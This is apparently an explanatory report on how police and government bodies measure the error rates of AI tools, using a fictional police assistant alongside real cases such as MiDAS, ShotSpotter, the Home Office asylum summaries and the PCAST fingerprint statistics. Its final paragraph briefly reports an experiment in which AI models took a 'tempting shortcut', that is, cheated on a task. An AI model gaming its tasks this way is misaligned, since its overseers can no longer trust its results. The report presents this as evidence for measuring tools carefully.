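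The cases that reach court are unlikely to be typical. Lipps had bank records from another state, and Osorio could show that he was not at the bank. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes a lawsuit by a third man, who told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. Someone who had been home alone might have had no such evidence, and the error might never have been discovered.

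CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. This count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody has published how many searches American police ran, how many leads they followed or how many arrests resulted. For example, 15 known wrongful arrests would be 1.5 percent of 1,000 arrests but 0.015 percent of 100,000. Both percentages would be minimums because they leave out undiscovered wrongful arrests.

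NIST can calculate error rates for the same technology because it runs the searches itself and knows who is in each photograph. In its 2018 tests, with a database of 26.6 million photographs, the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. Programs have improved since then.

However, this rate describes searches for people who are in the database, mostly using clear police portraits, so it does not predict wrongful arrests. A detective may have a blurred picture of somebody who is not in the database. Unless the program requires a minimum score, it will still list the closest faces, just as the FBI's fingerprint search listed Brandon Mayfield. Whether an innocent person goes to jail depends largely on what the detective does next.

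### Fraud findings in Michigan

An audit can produce an error rate if it covers every decision in a defined group or a random sample of them. Michigan's unemployment agency audited every decision in one such group after its automated system had accused thousands of people of fraud.

The agency introduced the system, called MiDAS, in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between benefit claims and other records, and often issued a finding of fraud without anyone on staff examining the case. The agency could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. After complaints and lawsuits, the agency re-examined 22,427 automated findings and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 percent.

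IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported a larger count in 2018. Of 40,195 fully automated findings, 85 percent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong, so human involvement did not make the findings reliable. The gap between the two rates does not show how much staff involvement helped, because the cases staff handled may have been different to begin with.

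The 93 percent is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of honest claimants whom MiDAS accused. It also doesn't measure how much real fraud the system missed. To measure that, the agency would have had to re-examine claims that MiDAS had not flagged. Likewise, if Northmere checked only the answers in which its assistant reported a threat, it would never find the threats that the assistant overlooked.

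### Gunshot alerts that police could not confirm

Michigan could settle most of its cases from records, but that is often impossible with ShotSpotter, which uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire and alert the police. In 2021 Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that the company had classified as probable gunshots over 17 months. Police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The records gave no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9 percent.

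The inspector general concluded only that alerts rarely led to documented evidence of a gun crime. Some of the nine in ten alerts without such evidence may still have been correct. A gunman can fire and leave before police arrive, and a revolver does not eject its cartridge cases. Officers may also find evidence but fail to connect it to the alert in their records.

ShotSpotter replied that the report did not call its accuracy into question, and that an independent audit had found it to be 97 percent accurate, based on feedback from customers. But customer feedback can miss false alerts, because police can report one only if they learn that it was false, and after most alerts in Chicago they found no evidence either way. The error rate is low if every alert without a complaint counts as correct and very high if every alert without evidence counts as false, but neither calculation shows how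 many alerts came from real gunshots.

Northmere will have the same problem with leads. Suppose its assistant suggests 100 links between burglaries. Detectives confirm 20, refute 15 and can't settle the other 65. The share of wrong links is then between 15 and 80 percent. The force should publish all three counts, and it can narrow the range by further investigating a random sample of the unresolved links.

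### Re-examining answers at random

A police force can routinely arrange the kind of independent second examination that exposed the Mayfield error, and choose the cases at random instead of waiting for somebody to doubt one. Northmere does it like this:

1. The records system keeps every question and answer, including answers that detectives ignored.
2. Each week a program picks ten answers at random.
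3. A reviewer gets the question and the case file as it stood when the detective asked. Without seeing the assistant's answer, the reviewer writes one.
4. A second reviewer compares the two answers and checks them against the file.
5. If the assistant made a material error, the second reviewer tells the detective the same day and records whether the detective had already caught it.

The final step matters because these are real cases. A detective may be about to arrest somebody because of the error.

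Suppose Northmere reviews 500 of a year's 20,000 answers and finds that 60, or 12 percent, are wrong. If detectives reported only 24 errors among the 20,000, a force that relied on their reports would have put the rate at about 0.1 percent.

At 45 minutes per answer, the reviews would take 375 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. That is much less work than creating fictional cases, and the sample has the same mix of easy and hard questions as real work. But reviewers have to work out the right answers themselves and will sometimes be wrong.

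### Estimating the errors that reviewers miss

Northmere can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same material separately. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two people review the same batch of summaries. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 errors on both lists. Together they have found 50 different errors. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all errors, then 30 is half of the total, which must be 60:

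40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

About ten errors have therefore escaped both reviewers.

The calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. But both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low.

The underestimate can be large. Suppose there are 100 errors, 40 of them easy to find and 60 hard. Each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding an easy error and a 10 percent chance of finding a hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 42 errors, and 33 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about 53 errors in total. The reviewers have already found 51, so they would conclude that only two or three remain, when the true number is 49.

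Two reviewers with the same training are especially likely to miss the same errors, as are two AI models that learned from similar data. Northmere should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. It can also have its reviewers work in different ways, with one checking each sentence of a summary against the file and the other reading the file first and listing what the summary should contain. But the first method is better at finding invented claims and the second at finding omissions, so the reviewers' lists of errors might overlap too little, which would make the estimate too high. Estimating each kind of error separately reduces this problem.

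### Comparing work with and without the assistant

Random re-examination shows how often an assistant is wrong in use, but finding out whether detectives would make fewer errors without it requires a comparison. *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), by the law enforcement subcommittee of NAIAC, a committee that advises the US president on AI, ranks six ways to make that comparison. They appear below from weakest to strongest, as Northmere might apply them to summaries of case files.

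| Design | What Northmere would compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched case study | A case summarised with the assistant and a similar one without it | Too few cases |
| Before and after | Summaries from the year before the assistant arrived and the year after | Something else may have changed |
| Difference in differences | The change at Northmere and the change at a force without the assistant | The two forces may not be alike |
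| Staggered rollout | Stations that already have the assistant and stations still waiting for it | Stations may differ, or learn from one another |
| Randomised controlled trial | Cases that a computer randomly assigns to be summarised with or without the assistant | Detectives may use the assistant on the wrong cases |
| Blind randomised trial | The same, but detectives don't know who or what wrote the summary | Detectives may guess |

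NAIAC uses the example of a police department that introduces an AI tool in December 2019 to illustrate the weakness of a before-and-after comparison. The pandemic changed crime and policing a few months later, so the tool could get credit or blame for changes it didn't cause.

Comparison with a second force can help separate the tool's effect from other changes. Suppose material errors in Northmere's summaries fall from 6 to 4 percent after it introduces the assistant. At a neighbouring force with no assistant, they fall from 6 to 5 percent over the same period, perhaps because of new national training. The estimated effect of the assistant is then a drop of one percentage point instead of two. This estimate is valid only if the two forces' error rates would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

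Random assignment removes the need for that assumption, as long as it is really random. NAIAC warns against letting officers choose whether to take part. It also warns that officers who use the tool can pass on what they learn from it in conversation with colleagues in the comparison group. There may also be an ethical objection to withholding a tool that could produce a valuable lead in a serious case.

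The Manchester trial of Draft One was randomised but not blind, because officers knew whether they were using the software. Blinding would be just as difficult with a chatbot. It is easier with summaries, because Northmere can put the assistant's summaries and experienced officers' summaries into the same template before a detective reads them. The detective's next steps then cannot depend on knowing that a machine wrote the summary.

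NAIAC ranks the designs by how well they show that the tool caused a difference. Even the best design will fail if the force cannot recognise an error, so NAIAC says that researchers need a measure of the truth that doesn't depend on the tool and that they can collect both when the tool is used and when it isn't.

The most convenient measures often miss errors. NAIAC cites a before-and-after study of Miami's Real Time Crime Center, in which violent crime cases that received the center's help had 66 percent better odds of being cleared than similar cases without it. If police cleared 30 percent of cases without help, that would mean about 42 percent with it. But American police can usually count a case as cleared once they have arrested and charged someone, so a wrongful arrest can look like a success. NAIAC also suggests measuring false arrests, but police may not know about them. Northmere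 should therefore re-examine random samples of cases from both groups, using reviewers who do not know which group a case came from.

NAIAC also recommends calculating error rates separately for different groups. In 2019, NIST found that many facial recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. For a text assistant, Northmere might compare error rates between cases in which witnesses spoke through an interpreter and cases in which they did not. The force could use any difference to decide which cases to examine more closely, but a difference would not prove discrimination, because the cases may differ in other ways.

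### Police evaluations in Britain

The College of Policing is leading several evaluations of AI tools. The one most relevant to error rates covers CoPA, an assistant that answers officers' questions about procedure, evidence and the law using nationally approved sources. According to the College's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police are piloting CoPA, and the evaluation will compare its accuracy with that of other assistants. The work was due to finish in March 2026, but the College's project description gives no results.

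Northmere would learn little about its own assistant from accuracy on these questions. The law on searching a car is the same for every officer, so an expert can write the correct answer once. But questions about a case file have a different answer in every case, and the evidence may be contradictory.

The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* covers an AI agent that helps sergeants review the reasons officers give for stopping and searching people. British Transport Police developed the agent and is also one of the forces testing it, though an outside research company is involved. The College's guidance advises forces to consider an independent evaluator, such as a local university, for higher-risk tools that have had little testing or only internal testing. A report led by Northumbria University goes further, calling for independent national evaluation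 of police AI tools beyond facial recognition, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

More information is available about an AI tool outside policing. To decide asylum claims, caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, have to read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the ministry tested a language model that summarises these transcripts. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases in which caseworkers could use the tool with 95 in which they could not.

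Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. However, the Home Office chose units based on availability, relied on staff to record their own work, and did not report random assignment.

A more serious limitation is that technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it. They removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The finding about decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that passed this check, and the pilot could not show how caseworkers would respond to inaccurate or incomplete ones.

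Even so, 23 percent of the 26 users who answered the survey, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was small and recommended a full evaluation after any wider rollout.

In April 2026 an MP asked about the error rates of the summary tool and of a second tool that searches country policy documents. Norris (2026), answering for the government in *Asylum*, gave the pilot's 9 percent figure for summaries but no error rate for the policy search. The summary tool went into operation on 27 April, and Norris told Parliament the next day that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

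Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Illingworth (2026) adds in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading them. This is a little overstated, because a summary may also help people navigate a long document. But the pilot figures imply that the average review fell from about 72 minutes to 49, which leaves less time to notice omissions in the summary.

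After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. The published figures do not account for the remaining 19. Summaries that failed or raised other concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If the second review is more reliable, the failure rate is about 15 percent (30 of 203).

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaign group that obtained these figures called both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9 percent. A change in the definition of failure complicates the comparison. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. In the later checks, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or scored badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also scored whether it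 had left out the most important facts, but a bad score for omissions could not make it fail. Applying the pilot's definition to the later checks might therefore have produced even higher rates.

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3 percent of summaries. A random sample of 203 summaries would give a useful estimate of the error rate whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000, but checking such a small share does little to protect applicants. In the pilot, specialists removed the bad summaries they found, but after the rollout nearly every summary reached a caseworker unchecked.

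The Home Office learned far more about the tool's errors by checking 203 summaries than by waiting for complaints. Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The Home Office has not published how many summaries the tool produced in that time, but the campaigners estimate that the department handled about 70,000 cases. Even if it used the tool in only a tenth of them, a 22 percent failure rate would mean more than 1,500 failed summaries.

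The policy search tool has had less scrutiny. In the pilot, users said it gave enough information and references for 82 percent of queries, but that measures their satisfaction rather than its accuracy. Specialists kept testing it after its rollout in 2025 but had stopped by August 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors both tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate, which had described one tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied", has asked the campaigners for more information while it plans next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

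## Calculating the error rate and its uncertainty

A test or review produces counts, such as the 45 failed summaries among the 203 that Home Office specialists checked. To turn these into an error rate, Northmere has to choose what to divide by. It then has to estimate how much the rate might have differed with another sample.

### Three rates from the same counts

Suppose Northmere's assistant compares burglary reports in pairs and suggests which pairs describe burglaries by the same offender. Each pair is a candidate link and falls into one of four groups.

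| | Assistant reports a link | Assistant reports no link |
|---|---|---|
| The link is real | True positive | False negative |
| The link is not real | False positive | True negative |

Three rates follow:

false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

false negative rate = false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives)

predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

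The first two rates describe what the assistant does when a link is false and when it is real. A detective who receives a reported link wants to know the predictive value, which is the share of reported links that are real.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate links are real, and the assistant finds 90 percent of the real links and wrongly reports 1 percent of the others. It will report 9 real links and about 10 false ones, so fewer than half of the links it reports are real. This share depends heavily on how many of the candidates are real, even if the assistant's two rates stay the same.

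| Real links among 1,000 | Real links reported | False links reported | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

A supplier that tested the assistant on equal numbers of real and false links could advertise a predictive value of 99 percent even if half the links it reports in actual use are false.

PCAST gives a shorter form of the same calculation. The detection rate divided by the false positive rate is 90 ÷ 1 = 90, and there are 99 false candidates for each real one. The predictive value is therefore 90 ÷ (90 + 99), or 48 percent. For four in five reported links to be right, the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate would have to be four times 99, so the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2 percent.

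PCAST wrote that a forensic method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent, and perhaps much lower. At 5 percent, only 15 percent of the reported links in this example would be right. PCAST also warned about methods that rarely detect anything. If an assistant reported 1 percent of real links and 1 percent of false ones, its report of a link would not make that link any more likely to be real. PCAST called it a fallacy to defend such a method by arguing that it seldom succeeds but did succeed this time.

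How low the error rate needs to be depends on how the output will be used, as PCAST noted in its addendum. A list of links that is half wrong may be useful if a detective can check each link in an hour, but it does not justify an arrest.

Northmere will rarely know how many candidate links are real, but it can still measure predictive value directly by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the links that the assistant reported.

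### No errors in 300 answers

Suppose Northmere tests a new version of its assistant on fictional cases hidden in ordinary work. After excluding the cases that somebody recognised as tests, the force has 300 answers, none with a material error. The observed error rate is zero, but if the true rate were 1 percent, the force would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no material errors in 300 answers.

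By convention, statisticians stop treating an error rate as plausible once the chance of so good a result falls below 5 percent. The rate at which this happens is the upper 95 percent confidence limit. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit takes two lines to find:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × p ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the second line. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3 divided by the number of answers. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 answers it gives 1 percent, or 200 material errors in the 20,000 answers that detectives receive each year.

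| Answers tested | Upper limit with no errors | Errors per 20,000 answers at that limit | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.16% |

To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a material error, Northmere would need 3,000 answers with no material errors. At ten questions per fictional case and three days' writing per case, the test would take 900 working days to prepare. The force could prepare it faster by reusing real questions.

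The rule gives a limit of about 2.1 percent for Houston's hidden firearms tests, in which examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons. The rule is a good approximation for samples larger than about 30, but for smaller ones the tester should solve the first line exactly. PCAST gives the example of a study with no false positives in 25 tests, where the true rate might still be about 1 in 9.

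A result of zero also depends on how thoroughly reviewers looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. If Northmere's reviewers notice only 80 percent of material errors, the limit rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports, which are comparable to what arrives in the Home Office's inbox. The paper also notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, so Northmere should present the 1 percent as an upper limit, not as its best estimate.

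### When there are some errors

For results with a fair number of errors, most testers use a different formula:

standard error = √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of answers)

The 95 percent range runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. When Northmere re-examined 500 random answers, it found 60 wrong. The measured rate was therefore 12 percent, with a range of about 9 to 15 percent, or roughly 1,800 to 3,000 wrong answers a year.

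If a test finds no errors, this formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true error rate may be above zero. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of AI tests with known error rates to see how often the usual 95 percent range contained the true rate. With 100 questions, it did so 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had recommended the usual formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of questions. Northmere's tests are smaller and material errors are rare, so the force should use the Wilson or Bayesian interval.

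PCAST lists four accepted methods for calculating the upper limit on the error rate. When 100 tests produce no errors, they give limits of 1.9, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.2 percent. PCAST considered any of these fit to report to a jury, but a supplier that could choose a method after the test would probably choose the one with the lowest limit, so the force should name its method beforehand.

The range also depends on which questions the rate is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is less certain, because another selection of test questions might have been easier or harder. Northmere needs to estimate accuracy on the wider set, since its detectives will ask new questions. No formula can correct this estimate if the test questions do not resemble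 the ones that detectives ask.

Comparing two versions of an assistant can take thousands of questions. Suppose the old version gets 12 percent of questions wrong and the new one 10 percent. If Northmere gave each version its own set of questions, it would need about 3,800 per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for analysing AI tests, includes a calculator for this.

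Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions. Suppose that out of 500 questions, the old version gets 60 wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong, including 45 that both get wrong. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the new version could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points worse to 6 points better. Comparing the results question by question suggests that it is between 0.3 and 3.7 points better. The second range is narrower because the two versions mostly got the same questions wrong.

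### When answers come from the same file

The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent, and Northmere's are not. Its 300 answers came from 30 case files, ten from each. If a file contains two men called Martin Hale or a badly scanned statement, the assistant may get several questions about it wrong for the same reason. Ten answers from one file therefore give the force less information about the error rate than ten answers from ten files.

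Statisticians measure this with the within-file correlation. It is 0 if answers from the same file are no more alike than answers from different files, and 1 if the assistant always gets every question about a file right or every one wrong. The paper *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers per file − 1) × correlation

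With ten answers per file and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 answers carry as much information as about 158 independent ones (300 ÷ 1.9). The upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent (3 ÷ 158).

There were no material errors in this test, so Northmere cannot use it to calculate the correlation between them. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) deals with the same problem. In three trials, dentists and others applied fluoride varnish 10,249 times to the teeth of 2,424 children, and the researchers found no harm from it. Most children had several treatments, and an allergic child might have reacted to every one. The researchers therefore published upper limits of 0.035, 0.092 and 0.148 percent, for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. Northmere can also publish an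 upper limit for each of these correlations.

| Within-file correlation | Equivalent independent answers | Upper limit | Errors per 20,000 answers at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 380 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 1,100 |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 2,000 |

The force can estimate the correlation from minor errors in the same test, though material errors may cluster differently. It can also reduce the correlation's effect on the limit by using more files. With three questions on each of 100 files, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the limit only to 1.2 percent, but the files would take 300 working days to write instead of 90.

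Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the same adjustment raised the standard error by only 10 percent. Miller advises testers to publish the number of passages alongside the number of questions.

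Repeated answers to the same question need the same treatment. If Northmere asks 60 questions five times each, it has 300 answers but only 60 different questions. *evalci* repeatedly draws whole groups of related answers at random and measures how much the error rate varies between draws. This works only when the results include some errors, because otherwise every draw gives an error rate of zero.

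### A Bayesian analysis of the fingerprint data

The rule of three shows only that an error rate above 1 percent would rarely produce such a good result. Many readers will wrongly take it to mean that the error rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent. A Bayesian analysis can support a statement of that kind. It gives every possible error rate a starting probability, called the prior, and then uses the test results to update those probabilities.

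If Northmere starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then after 300 independent answers with no material error, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent. This is the same figure as before, but it now depends on the starting assumption, called the prior. If the previous version had made material errors in 4 percent of answers, the force might have good reason to choose a less optimistic or more specific prior.

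In *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, Hendricks and Neumann (2019) applied this kind of analysis to the 2011 fingerprint study. They objected to PCAST's claim that answers in black-box studies are independent. Each examiner in the study judged about 100 pairs, many examiners judged the same pair, and some had similar training. Writing down a formula for all these connections would have required a table with a row and a column for each of the 17,121 decisions.

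The researchers used simulation instead. A computer picked plausible error rates for examiners as a group, gave each of the 169 simulated examiners slightly different rates, and generated a complete set of decisions. It did this a million times, and the researchers then worked out which rates best reproduced the real results.

The estimated false positive rate was 0.15 percent of all different-source pairs shown, with a 95 percent range from 0 to 0.48 percent. A standard calculation that treated the decisions as independent gave a range of 0.04 to 0.24 percent, so allowing for dependence doubled the upper end.

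The simulation accounted for each examiner making many decisions, but not for many examiners judging the same pair. Its results also depend partly on the priors, which the researchers set close to the original study's estimates. Its figures for individual examiners are harder to trust. It estimated a rate of almost zero for the only examiner who made two false matches, and its highest rate for an examiner who made only one. Hendricks and Neumann suggest that the first examiner may have been unlucky, or that the method cannot distinguish individuals well. The second explanation seems more likely, because each examiner judged only about 33 different-source pairs.

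### From 0.1 percent to 1 in 306

The FBI and Noblis researchers reported a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000, for the 2011 study, based on six false matches. PCAST used the same six false matches and reported that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306.

| Six false matches divided by | Number | Rate | One error in | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different-source pairs shown | 5,543 | 0.11% | 924 | |
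| Pairs with a print good enough for identification | 4,083 | 0.15% | 681 | 1 in 344 |
| The same pairs, without inconclusive answers | 3,628 | 0.17% | 604 | 1 in 306 |

The researchers used the second row and rounded 0.15 percent down to 0.1 percent. PCAST used the third row because evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite conclusion. It imagined a method that, in 1,000 tests, gives 990 inconclusive results, ten false matches and no correct answers. The method's false positive rate would be 1 percent if calculated from all tests, but 100 percent if calculated from definite answers only.

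PCAST then gave most weight to the upper limit, arguing that underestimating the rate is the main danger in court. Using the upper limit instead of the estimate made the largest difference, roughly doubling the rate, whereas removing the inconclusive answers only raised it from 1 in 681 to 1 in 604.

Even PCAST mislabelled its denominator in one place. Its main text gives 3,628 as the number of pairs that examiners had judged good enough for identification, but the actual number was 4,083. The smaller number excludes 455 inconclusive answers, as a footnote and a table show.

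An upper limit published without the estimate can also mislead, because it depends on the size of the study as well as the examiners' accuracy. In PCAST's table, a pilot study with no false matches in 14 comparisons has a limit of 1 in 5, while a larger study with 17 false matches in 711 has a limit of 1 in 28. A reader who saw only the limits would think that examiners did much worse in the pilot study. Hendricks and Neumann add that saying a rate "could be" as high as some figure does not show how likely that is.

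Removing errors after a test can change the rate more than any of these choices. In the Miami-Dade police study of fingerprint examiners, 42 of 995 definite answers on different-source pairs (4.2 percent) were false matches. The researchers thought 35 of them were probably clerical mistakes but could not be sure. Without those 35, the rate is 0.7 percent. PCAST gave both figures but considered it wrong to drop errors after seeing the results. Likewise, if Northmere finds that a detective uploaded the wrong file, the resulting error counts unless the rules written before the test exclude it.

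### Whether an average applies to one case

The chance that a particular answer is wrong can differ from the assistant's overall error rate. In Northmere's earlier test with hard questions, the assistant got 12 percent of all questions wrong, but the rate was 10 percent for ordinary questions and 50 percent for hard ones. A detective reading one answer therefore can't assume that it has a 12 percent chance of being wrong.

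As PCAST pointed out, the evidence in a case may not resemble the evidence in the studies. *Commentary on* (Morrison, 2025) makes the same objection in more detail to two proposals for turning examiners' conclusions into numbers. Both proposals pooled results from many examiners, but the examiner in a given case may be much better or worse than average. A smudged print on a rough surface is also harder to judge than a clear one on glass. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), on the FBI and Ames study, likewise warns that its confidence limits apply to a group of randomly chosen examiners who each make one comparison, not to any one examiner. Khan and Carriquiry doubt that such a rate describes even the profession as a whole, because the examiners were volunteers who left many comparisons unanswered.

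*United States Department of Justice Statement on the PCAST Report* rejects the idea that only black-box studies can establish error rates. It argues that courts may admit expert testimony based on experience, but this is a point about legal admissibility and does not provide an error rate.

One argument for using an average is that even a rough figure from a study would be much closer to the truth than the mock jurors' guess of one false match in 5.5 million comparisons. Jurors can also adjust the figure themselves. PCAST describes a view that they should hear the measured rates and weigh them against the other evidence. If a method wrongly matches 1 in 100 people but two witnesses place the defendant 1,000 miles away, a juror can reasonably conclude that the match is an error.

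An average error rate is not the probability of error in a particular case. That objection is correct, but it does not show that a detective or juror would be better off with no figure, as long as whoever presents the average says what it is an average of.

Publishing separate rates for different types of case answers much of the objection. PCAST wanted future fingerprint studies to report error rates by the quality of the print. Morrison proposes going further with a Bayesian model. It starts from the results of many examiners and gradually gives more weight to one examiner's own results on blind tests, in conditions like those of the case. He has demonstrated a simple version but describes the full model as future work.

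Northmere could use the simple version for its fraud unit. Across the whole force, the assistant gets 12 percent of questions wrong. The analyst counts this figure as 100 test questions with 12 errors. The fraud unit's first blind tests produce 13 errors in 50 questions, or 26 percent. The combined estimate is (12 + 13) ÷ (100 + 50), or 17 percent. If the unit later has 104 errors in 400 questions, still 26 percent, the estimate rises to 116 ÷ 500, or 23 percent. The force-wide figure affects the estimate less as the unit's own results accumulate. The analyst must judge how much weight to give it at the start, and that weight should be small if units differ greatly.

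Morrison's concern about differences between examiners is less serious for AI, because every detective using the same version of the assistant has, in effect, the same examiner. But cases still differ, and so do the ways detectives word their questions and check the answers.

Error rates by type are less certain because each covers fewer tests. Only two of Northmere's 30 files contain interviews through an interpreter, and those two files give 20 answers. With no material errors among them, the upper limit on the error rate is about 14 percent if the answers are independent and about 25 percent with a within-file correlation of 0.1. Narrower types would have higher limits. The force should choose a few broad types before the test, because anyone who defines them afterwards can find one that makes the assistant look excellent or terrible.

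### A model results statement

Northmere's statement on its new version begins with a short summary:

> In 300 answers from hidden tests, the assistant made no material errors. The true rate of material errors could still be about 1.9 percent, which would mean 380 answers with material errors a year. Eight percent of the test answers contained a minor or trivial error.

The details follow in a table.

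| Item | What Northmere states |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2.1 in the force's records system, with the supplier's standard settings. It searched one case file at a time. Detectives wrote their own questions and had to open cited pages before acting. |
| Period | 1 March to 30 June 2026, with no change of version or settings |
| Test cases | 33 fictional files, with ten questions about each |
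| Who ran the test | Northmere's own test team wrote the files. A university held the answer key and marked the answers. |
| Recognised tests | Detectives or the assistant recognised three of the 33 cases. The main results leave out those 30 answers, which also contained no material errors. |
| Missing answers | None. The assistant responded to every question. |
| Definition of a material error | One that could change an investigative or legal decision |
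| Material errors | 0 of 300 answers |
| Upper 95 percent limit | 1.9%, by the rule of three, with a within-file correlation of 0.1. The limit would be 1% with no correlation and 10% with complete correlation. |
| Source of the correlation | An estimate from the minor and trivial errors. Material errors may cluster differently. |
| All errors | 24 of 300 answers (8%), with a 95 percent range of about 4 to 12% |
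| Questions the file could answer | 240, of which 210 answers were correct, 18 were wrong and 12 were "cannot tell" |
| Questions the file could not answer | 60, of which 54 answers were "cannot tell" and 6 were wrong |
| Predictive value | Of the 234 answers other than "cannot tell", 210 (90%) were correct. In real work, where about 5% of questions have no answer in the file, the figure would be about 92%. |
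| Upper limits by type of case | Short files, about 4% (150 answers). Long files, about 4% (130). Files with interpreted interviews, about 25% (20). No type had a material error. |
| Marking | Two reviewers marked each answer separately and disagreed on seven. A prosecutor decided those. |
| Results removed after the test began | None, apart from the recognised tests, which the rules excluded in advance |
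| Errors that detectives caught | 9 of 24 |
| Comparison with detectives working alone | Not measured |
| Not covered | Transcription, translation, searches across several cases, and any other version of the assistant |

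## Keeping the measurement current and making it public

Northmere's results statement describes version 4.2.1 of its assistant between March and June 2026. If the supplier releases a new version in July, the force no longer has a measured error rate for the system its detectives are using.

### Why the figure goes out of date

A fingerprint examiner's performance is fairly stable. In the 2012 retest, examiners repeated most of their identifications and exclusions. But a supplier can replace an assistant's model overnight, and its behaviour can change a lot even when the version number changes only slightly. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took the tempting shortcut much less often than Fable 5.1. That experiment measured cheating rather than accuracy, but we can't assume that accuracy stays fixed when other behaviour shifts this much.

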